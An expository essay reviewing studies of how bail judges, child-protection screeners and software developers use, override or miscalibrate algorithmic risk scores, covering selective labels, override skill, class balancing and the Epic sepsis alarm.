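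A bail judge decides whether someone who has been arrested will wait for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a report on each defendant. The report gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. An algorithm computes them by adding up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The report recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

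The report also contains facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charge, the defendant's address, and an officer's notes on mental illness or danger to others. If a judge knows of a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overruling the score, she probably read about it there. Judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, which takes place by video, lasts less than five minutes, and almost never includes the prosecutor.

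Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge detains 20 of them, and 8 of the 80 she releases miss their court date. If she chose the 20 at random, about 2 of them would also have missed it, and she jailed about 18 people needlessly. If she was good at identifying who would miss court, perhaps 15 of the 20 would have missed it. The court's records would be the same in both cases. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decisions select which outcomes become known.

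Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, which is close to random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate how many of those detained by strict judges would have got into trouble if released.

### New York judges and an algorithm they never saw

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only facts the judges also had. They then had the algorithm detain the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges had released, until the share detained matched that of stricter judges. The algorithm's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

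In Kleinberg and colleagues' main simulation, the algorithm cut missed court dates by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more missed dates. These figures depend partly on the assumption that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar records. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were information.

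The New York judges had not seen this algorithm's predictions, so the study compares human and statistical prediction, as Meehl did, and doesn't directly test overruling. Its results might also be explained without faulty judgment, since the judges may have predicted well but been more reluctant to jail some people than others, or may have known things that were not in the data.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) tested the 25 busiest judges, who had heard 243,118 cases between them. A judge passed if any private information and any view of how harmful each kind of mistake is could make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. That view could depend on the defendant's race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony. At least 20% of the judges still failed. Those judges treated high-risk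 and low-risk defendants too much alike. The test would wrongly fail a judge whose view depended on something else, such as whether the defendant had a family to support.

### Judges who overrule a score they have seen

The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study saw the algorithm's recommendations. The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and early 2020. Judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of recommendations overall.

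A strict judge will have less misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people she releases simply because she releases fewer of them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate the unseen outcomes of detained defendants, they plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for many score cut-offs. The extension was usually short because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants.

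Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

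The averages show how experienced judges could do worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that if judges had released everyone, the rate would have been 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges had on average jailed the safer people. The 14.7% estimate could be off by two points in either direction. But even if the true figure were 16.7%, the rate among detained defendants would have been only 21%, about five points higher than among those released.

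The algorithm is fairly simple. A more advanced one trained on the same information lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points and outperformed 95% of judges.

### What separates the better judges

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Because the results for individual judges were imprecise, Angelova and colleagues compared two groups. They called a judge low-skill if she was at least 90% likely to do worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points and high-skill judges lowered it by 1.5.

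The two groups overruled about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, political party and legal training didn't distinguish them either. The only background that did was police work, with former police officers 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Since the groups handled the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way, the difference probably came from how they used everything else:

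| | Low-skill judges | High-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the score | More reluctant to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, which predicted little | More cautious about an officer's warnings and violence against adults, which did predict misconduct |
| Conditions of release | Set money bail more often, by 10 points | Required drug or alcohol treatment more often, by 9 points, and supervision by 13 |
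| After an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime | Released 5.6 points fewer people over the next four shifts | No significant change |
| What they called important in a survey | Race | Mental health, addiction and money |

The reaction to unrelated crimes is the clearest example of a false broken leg, meaning information that seems to justify overruling the score but doesn't. These crimes are rare, and the judge who hears such a case is usually not the one who released the defendant, so the case is almost no help in assessing the next defendant. Most of the extra detentions were of defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing, and misconduct among the people released didn't measurably fall. The survey is weaker evidence, because only 28 judges answered it.

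Because the researchers sorted judges by their results, some of the gap between the groups must be luck. To see how much, they split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted one more point of misconduct than the algorithm, the later cases showed 0.69 points more on average. Most of the measured difference therefore seems to be lasting skill.

These findings support both sides of the old dispute over whether people should overrule statistical predictions. Some judges do know of exceptional facts that the score misses, and they use them well. Most judges see such exceptions too often, as Dawes predicted. A low-skill judge's mistake resembles base-rate neglect, because she lets a weak detail outweigh the score.

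### Aims the score does not measure

A judge may also overrule a correct prediction because she cares about something other than risk. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law tells judges to consider only misconduct, so by the legal standard such a judge still does worse than the algorithm. To test whether other aims explained the result, the researchers counted only missed court dates as misconduct, then only new arrests, then only violent ones, and then weighted each offence by its cost to society. With the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers split defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in each group. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges weren't giving up accuracy for fairness.

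The law lets judges pursue more aims at sentencing than at bail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences in Virginia before and after the state gave judges a risk score. The state wanted judges to use the score to keep the least risky quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that if judges had followed the recommendations, far fewer people would have gone to prison with no loss of public safety.

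The Virginia judges' decisions to overrule the score were poor if judged only as predictions, partly because the judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because the young are less to blame. A judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 19-year-old may fully accept the prediction. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have mistaken such conflicting aims for prediction errors.

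This is a strong objection to counting every departure from a score as a mistake, but a weaker argument for leaving the matter to each judge. A state that wants courts to be lenient with young defendants can write that into the recommendation, so that they all benefit, whichever judge is on duty. Case-by-case discretion makes more sense for aims that nobody can specify in advance.

Judges may also have some aims the public would not endorse, such as avoiding blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a release went wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election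 followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon after. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A judge's willingness to overrule a recommendation can evidently depend on how vulnerable to blame she feels, as well as on what she knows about the defendant.

### A randomised trial in which the score did worse

The best evidence in the judges' favour comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. From 2017 to 2019, a court there showed the official setting bail a score called the Public Safety Assessment, and a recommendation based on it, in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The official chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return. An early analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that showing this information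 had little overall effect on decisions and suggested that the recommendations might be needlessly severe.

The same research group's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) goes further by comparing judges alone, judges with the score, and the recommendation alone in 1,891 first-arrest cases. A decision counted as an error if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. Whether the judge saw the score was randomised, so the two groups of defendants are alike and any difference in errors must come from the score. No case was decided on the recommendation alone, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst results it could have had, given the data.

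The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues counts how often judges and recommendations disagreed:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond where it recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail where it recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges moved slightly towards the recommendations, but their error rate stayed the same. Following the recommendations alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, and it wouldn't clearly have missed fewer people who went on to get into trouble. For new arrests, the data favour the judges if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed new arrest. At lower ratios, it is unclear which is better. The data didn't favour the recommendations alone at any ratio the researchers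 tested.

In the same study, Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when given the same inputs as the score. This is weak evidence about what a current model could do with the full case file.

The Dane County results conflict less with the mid-Atlantic results than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at equal release rates, so they measured only how well each identified risky people. In Dane County, the recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without the score imposed it in 25%. A rule that imposes bail on more people will impose it needlessly on more people, even if it ranks them well. This matters most when the outcome is rare. Only 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so if bail's only purpose is to prevent such crimes, imposing it on 36% of defendants means that at least 31%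 of all defendants get it needlessly. The county could have changed the threshold without changing the score. The trial therefore shows that judges improved on a harsh recommendation, which is a good reason to let them reject it, but not that they predict better than a score with a sensible threshold.

The score also seems to have been a weak predictor in this county. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. A judge loses little by ignoring a score that predicts poorly.

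Griffin and colleagues' results also show the limits of any bail decision. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the official saw the score. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with scores were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group, and time in jail didn't change either. The researchers estimate that the type of bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. If so, neither better scores nor better judges could have reduced crime much by changing the type of bail.

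Both of Ben-Michael and colleagues' papers use interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that scores change less than their supporters hope. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that introducing a score in a large Texas county cut pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect was gone after two months. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

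### What would justify a right to overrule

A judge can improve on a risk score only if she has information that the score lacks. The high-skill judges seem to have had such information, about addiction, mental illness and danger to particular people. Angelova and colleagues suggest building these facts into the algorithm, which would make them available to every judge but leave fewer good reasons to overrule the score. Some exceptions will always remain, because designers cannot anticipate every unusual fact that matters and the data behind a score are sometimes wrong. Child-protection screeners have caught data errors of this kind.

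A judge also has to object rarely when the score is right. Among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, about 14% would have committed misconduct, and judges overruled 12% of these recommendations. If a needless detention is as bad as a case of misconduct, more than half of the resulting detentions must be correct for overruling to do more good than harm. A judge who overrules that often would therefore have to detain at least 43% of the people who would commit misconduct and no more than 7% of the others. Many people would say that weeks of needless jail are worse than a missed appointment, and in that case an even larger share of her detentions must be correct. A court could ask her to name the fact that makes the case an exception, and could refuse reasons that its own records show to be poor predictors, such as an out-of-state address.

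Finally, the court has to know which judges overrule well, and it can't infer this from their seniority or confidence. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before they adopt it. For bail, the evidence would have to cover individual judges, and it accumulates slowly. To distinguish a judge who is 2.4 points worse than the algorithm from one who equals it, a court needs the outcomes of roughly 900 released defendants, which takes about 1,100 cases. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study averaged about 610 cases each. A court could pool several years of records, or set one policy for all judges until it has enough.

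A court eventually learns whether a judge was right to release someone against a recommendation, but not whether she was right to detain someone against one, because it never sees what that person would have done if released. It can check those detentions only by comparing her with colleagues who received similar cases. This is a reason to keep assigning cases at random, and perhaps to make detention against a recommendation harder than release, for example by requiring a second judge to agree.

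## Child-protection screeners who caught wrong scores

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did worse than the risk score they were free to overrule. Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have used the same freedom better. They see a risk score when they decide which reports of neglect the county should investigate, but they may disregard it. During the first 17 months, a software fault made many of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

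### From the phone call to the decision

Members of the public call the hotline, as do teachers and others who are legally required to report suspected maltreatment. The county must investigate every allegation of abuse, but most reports are about neglect, and staff can choose whether to investigate those. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) gives unsafe or unsanitary living conditions as an example of an allegation that is hard to judge.

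The call worker hears who is reporting, what they allege and how old the children are. She can also search the county's records on everyone involved, which include earlier reports, foster care and arrests. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that workers used to have little guidance on how to weigh these records and never learned what became of the families.

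In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. The tool does not use what the caller says. Its first version predicted two things for each child, removal from home and another report to the hotline, and showed the worker the highest score that any child in the family got on either. A high score could therefore mean only that someone was likely to report the family again. The county's own review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models* (2024), explains that later versions predict only removal, because a repeat report need not involve serious abuse or neglect.

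The worker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report for investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

### What workers did with wrong scores

The fault was that the database queries feeding the tool returned zeros for some facts about a family. The county could later calculate the score each family should have had. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared these correct scores with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

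In a follow-up with almost the same title, the same researchers found that the score on the screen was too low for 53% of reports, too high for 24% and right for only 22% (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). Most errors were small, and some arose only because the county's information about a family changed later. But even a small error could remove a flag, and 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag did not.

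Workers compensated well for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families in the first group later received services, compared with 15% in the second, which supports the workers' choices. When a family should have had a flag, workers investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

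Screeners were much worse at rejecting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the time when a flag appeared, and 57% of the time when the flag was wrong. Only 41 of the 932 flags in the follow-up's data were wrong. At the rates in the first paper, screeners would have rejected about 18 of these and about 300 of the correctly calculated flags. Rejecting a correctly calculated flag can be the right decision, because the flag is only a prediction of removal based on the family's past, and the call may give no reason to investigate.

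Fogliato and colleagues also found weak evidence of automation bias. Workers investigated the 41 wrongly flagged families more often than similar families without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. The researchers had too few cases to draw a firm conclusion.

Workers could probably compensate for these wrong scores more easily than for most errors. A false zero matters only if the true figure isn't zero, so the fault mainly affected families with something on record, and workers could still see those records. The errors were also not random, since families whose scores were too low turned out to need services more often than other families with the same correct score. Workers may therefore have responded to signs of danger without suspecting the tool, and they seem not to have noticed the fault itself.

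### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Fogliato and colleagues also calculated which families the county would have investigated if it had chosen them only by highest displayed score, keeping the number of investigations the same.

| Share of reports investigated | At least one Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
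| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced this bias by overriding the erroneous decisions. Fogliato and colleagues explain the smaller gap a little differently, attributing it to the other facts that workers took into account. They found no sign that workers responded differently to the same score when a child was Black.

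Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using reports from 2010 to 2020. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points from 11, mainly among families with high scores. This result is better for the tool than the unchanged gap in the table, which covers a much shorter period. Two of the paper's three authors helped develop the tool.

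These comparisons have different baselines, so workers using the tool may have produced a smaller gap than either the tool alone would have or workers did before they had it. A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, since Black and white children may face different risks. But Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and needless investigations, judged by later removals, became rarer for both groups.

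### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies depend on an accident and on comparisons over time. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, run in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The paper's latest version, from February 2026, covers 4,681 children.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning and discussed every new report until they agreed on what to do. The study randomly assigned each family to have its score shown to the team or hidden, and a family stayed in the same group if it was reported again. The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home, this time within two years. It drew mainly on the household's history with child protection and did not use the new report. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen displayed these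 percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores, which is risky because 15 out of 20 sounds much worse than a 14% chance.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. This makes the selective labels problem less severe than in the bail studies. Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group, which narrowly met the standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index. In January 2025, they had put the reduction in injury admissions at 29%, a figure readers may still come across.

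The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of cases but did not simply follow it. They investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score, and in both groups they investigated high-scoring children hardly more often than low-scoring ones. But they chose different children when they had the score. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards when the team had a score.

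A score can help by changing what the team discusses, even if it barely affects how often high-scoring children get a visit. When teams could see the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new report. The benefit occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

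There are also good reasons not to investigate some high-scoring families. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have added little. The teams seem to have become better at identifying these families when they could see the score. Among children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could.

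Results elsewhere are less consistent. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, so moving towards the score apparently helped. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a western county whose computer system could display the score only in morning meetings. Morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk families than afternoon teams, but this difference faded over time, and they treated high-risk families no differently.

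### Why screeners may have done better than judges

The most plausible explanation is that the call gives workers evidence that the score lacks. Suppose a family's history puts the chance of removal at 14%, and the caller describes something three times as common in cases where the child will need to be removed as in other cases. If the call is equally informative whatever the family's history, the worker should multiply the odds by three, which raises the chance to 33%. If the 14% already accounted for the call, the worker should leave it unchanged, and raising it to 33% would be signal dependence neglect.

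But bail judges also had information that the score lacked, and most used it badly. An out-of-state address does little to predict whether a defendant will come to court, whereas a call to the hotline is about the danger the worker has to judge. Information the score lacks makes a review useful only if it helps predict the outcome and the reviewer knows how much weight to give it. In Colorado, managers trained the teams with examples of when to set the score aside. One was a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. Another was a child with a long history and a new report that did not amount to abuse or neglect.

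Allegheny's workers could also see the records behind the score. When the tool received zeros, they could still see the correct history, so the records served as a separate check even though the tool was meant to use the same information. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many of these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to do so. The tool did not display the values it had used. Displaying them might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

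Screeners also needed the authority to depart from the score, but that can't explain why they did better than bail judges, who had even more of it. Feedback doesn't explain it either, if Allegheny's workers still heard nothing about how their cases turned out.

The Allegheny results could also reflect workers' distrust of the tool. Someone who ignored it completely would also investigate more of the families with wrongly low scores, because those families look worse in the records and perhaps on the phone. The workers did not ignore it. After the tool arrived, the share of families investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score called for a flag, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But a worker who gave every score a little weight, right or wrong, and relied mainly on her own judgment would produce much the same figures. The Colorado trial is better evidence that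 workers can use a score selectively, because showing it at random changed which children they chose.

Differences in measurement probably explain part of the contrast with the judges. The mid-Atlantic study tested whether judges or the algorithm prevented more misconduct. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a corrected version of the same score, but did not test whether the workers would have done better than the corrected score alone. Grading the Colorado teams on how well their choices predicted removal would have made them look like judges who ignore risk.

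Grimon and Mills tried to estimate how the Colorado tool would have done alone if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that no child would have been worse off for losing a visit that workers had chosen to make, which favours the tool. Under plausible assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams with the score did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The trial therefore gives much stronger evidence that the score helped workers than that their judgment added anything to it.

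The Dane County bail trial is a fairer comparison because it also randomized whether decision-makers saw a score, and the judges' error rate was the same with or without it. But that score predicted poorly, and the Colorado workers decided in groups, so the workers' separate information is not the only difference between the two studies. No study has varied the workers' information, access to the records and authority one at a time.

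If screeners caught wrong scores mainly because they had information the tool lacked, a more accurate score could make their review less useful. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping the tool's inputs narrow helped workers understand what they could add. A county that included the caller's account in the score would probably get better predictions, but a worker who then raised her estimate because of the call would be counting it twice. The county would have to test again whether workers improved decisions by departing from the score.

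## Developers who choose the training mix and the alarm threshold

Call workers in Allegheny County could compensate for a faulty score because they had the family's records. Users have less chance of noticing a fault in how developers built the system. Developers choose which cases a program learns from, which cases they test it on, how they measure its accuracy, and how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Each choice involves a base rate, and the base rate in the developers' data is often very different from the one users will encounter.

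### Correcting for the training mix

Developers often train a program on equal numbers of sick and healthy people even when the disease is rare, because a program that minimises its total number of errors may otherwise learn to ignore the disease. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) cite a mammography dataset on which always choosing the more common answer was right 97.68% of the time. A decision tree built from the same data was right about 97% of the time.

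Training on equal numbers avoids this problem, but it changes what the program's probabilities mean. Suppose such a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease that only 1% of a clinic's patients have. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. The odds started at 1 to 1 in the training data, so this patient's symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 4. At the clinic the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 99, or about 4%.

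The general correction is

odds at the clinic = program's odds × (base-rate odds at the clinic ÷ base-rate odds in training)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to derive a version of this correction that also works for more than two possible answers. It multiplies each answer's probability by that answer's real share of cases divided by its share in training, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For this patient, "sick" gets 0.80 × (0.01 ÷ 0.50) = 0.016 and "healthy" gets 0.20 × (0.99 ÷ 0.50) = 0.396. After rescaling, the probability of "sick" is 3.9%. Astronomers use the same correction in *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) to search for quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. They train their program on roughly equal numbers of each type of object, then adjust its probabilities to account for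 how rare quasars are.

The correction assumes that sick people at the clinic resemble sick people in the training data, and likewise for healthy people. If the training cases came from intensive care and the clinic sees early disease, the likelihood ratio is wrong, and changing the base rate won't fix it.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it changes what an alarm threshold means without changing the patients' ranking. If the clinic leaves the uncorrected program's threshold at 50%, the program will raise an alarm for anyone whose real chance of disease is above 1%. That is sensible only if a missed case does at least 99 times as much harm as a needless alarm.

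### Whether balancing helps

SMOTE, a popular way to balance training data, creates new examples of the rare class by blending pairs of similar real ones. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works citing the 2002 paper that introduced it. However, recent evidence suggests that balancing usually does little good when the aim is to predict risk.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten sets of medical data covering 605,842 patients. They balanced the training data by deleting common cases, duplicating rare ones or using SMOTE, and left the test data unchanged. None of the three methods made the models better at ranking patients by risk, and two made them very slightly worse. All three made the probabilities less accurate, raising the average squared error by 0.029 to 0.080. These increases are large, since for an outcome that affects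 5% of patients, giving everyone a 5% chance would produce an average squared error of only 0.0475.

Developers often balance the training data to catch more rare cases. Andersen and colleagues point out that developers can usually achieve this instead by lowering the threshold of a model trained on the natural mix. Correcting the probabilities after balancing should repair much of the damage, but the same paper cites simulations in which standard recalibration methods did not repair all of it.

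Balancing the test data is a worse mistake. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, that in 37% of applications the whole data set is balanced before some of it is set aside for testing. The test set then contains invented cases, some blended from cases used in training. It also contains far too many cases of the rare class. Suppose the benefits agency tested its fraud program, which flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, on equal numbers of each. About 95% of the flags would be right in the test, compared with 15% in use.

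### Advice from a skewed program

Von Felten and colleagues tested how a skewed training mix affects people who take a program's advice. They built two programs to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on a mix that was about 90% dengue, as might happen if a developer collected data during an outbreak. The skewed program got 95% of its training cases right but only 73% of the test cases. The balanced program got 83% of its training cases and 82% of the test cases right.

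The 46 participants, all members of the public, judged 60 fictitious patients with each program. They gave an answer, saw the program's, and could then change their own. The researchers picked the cases so that each program was right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced program | Skewed program |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong first answer when the program was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer when the program was wrong | 58% | 75% |

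Participants therefore resisted the skewed program's bad advice better, but they also rejected nearly all of its good advice. The researchers think people noticed the pattern in its errors and stopped relying on it. Some participants may have had a better reason to reject correct advice. Much of the program's advice was "dengue", and the researchers had told them that dengue was very rare, although that base rate did not match the cases in the experiment.

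The skewed program still influenced people's answers. Advice from the balanced program lowered the odds that participants would choose dengue rather than a cold by 21%, while advice from the skewed program raised them by about 58%. With the skewed program, participants also named dengue more often as the session went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice, whereas they named it less often with the balanced program. If this also happens at work, users' first impressions gradually become a less reliable check on the program.

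The researchers had planned to compare how often people changed their answers, but their analyses of dengue choices were exploratory. The sample was small, and the patients' symptoms were synthetic. The "balanced" program was trained on as many dengue cases as colds, so it too would need the base-rate correction to be suitable for real European patients.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

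Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and the chest X-ray program scored 0.85.

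Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an accuracy of 0.63. The program raised an alarm for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and an alarm raised a patient's chance of having it only to 12%. On a test set with equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, about two-thirds of the alarms would have been right.

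Staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, because about 12% of those examined would have it. The journal first printed this number as 15, an error that dividing 1 by 12% would have revealed, and corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and said that each hospital should set its own. But Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the accuracy of 0.63, because that measure depends only on how the program ranks patients.

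The labels explain more of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated each one to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the evaluation, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

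A prediction is of little use once a clinician suspects the disease. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later study in which the tool correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

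Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction program in 2022. It uses a newer definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To make the results comparable, they set each threshold so that the program caught 60% of sepsis cases.

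| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

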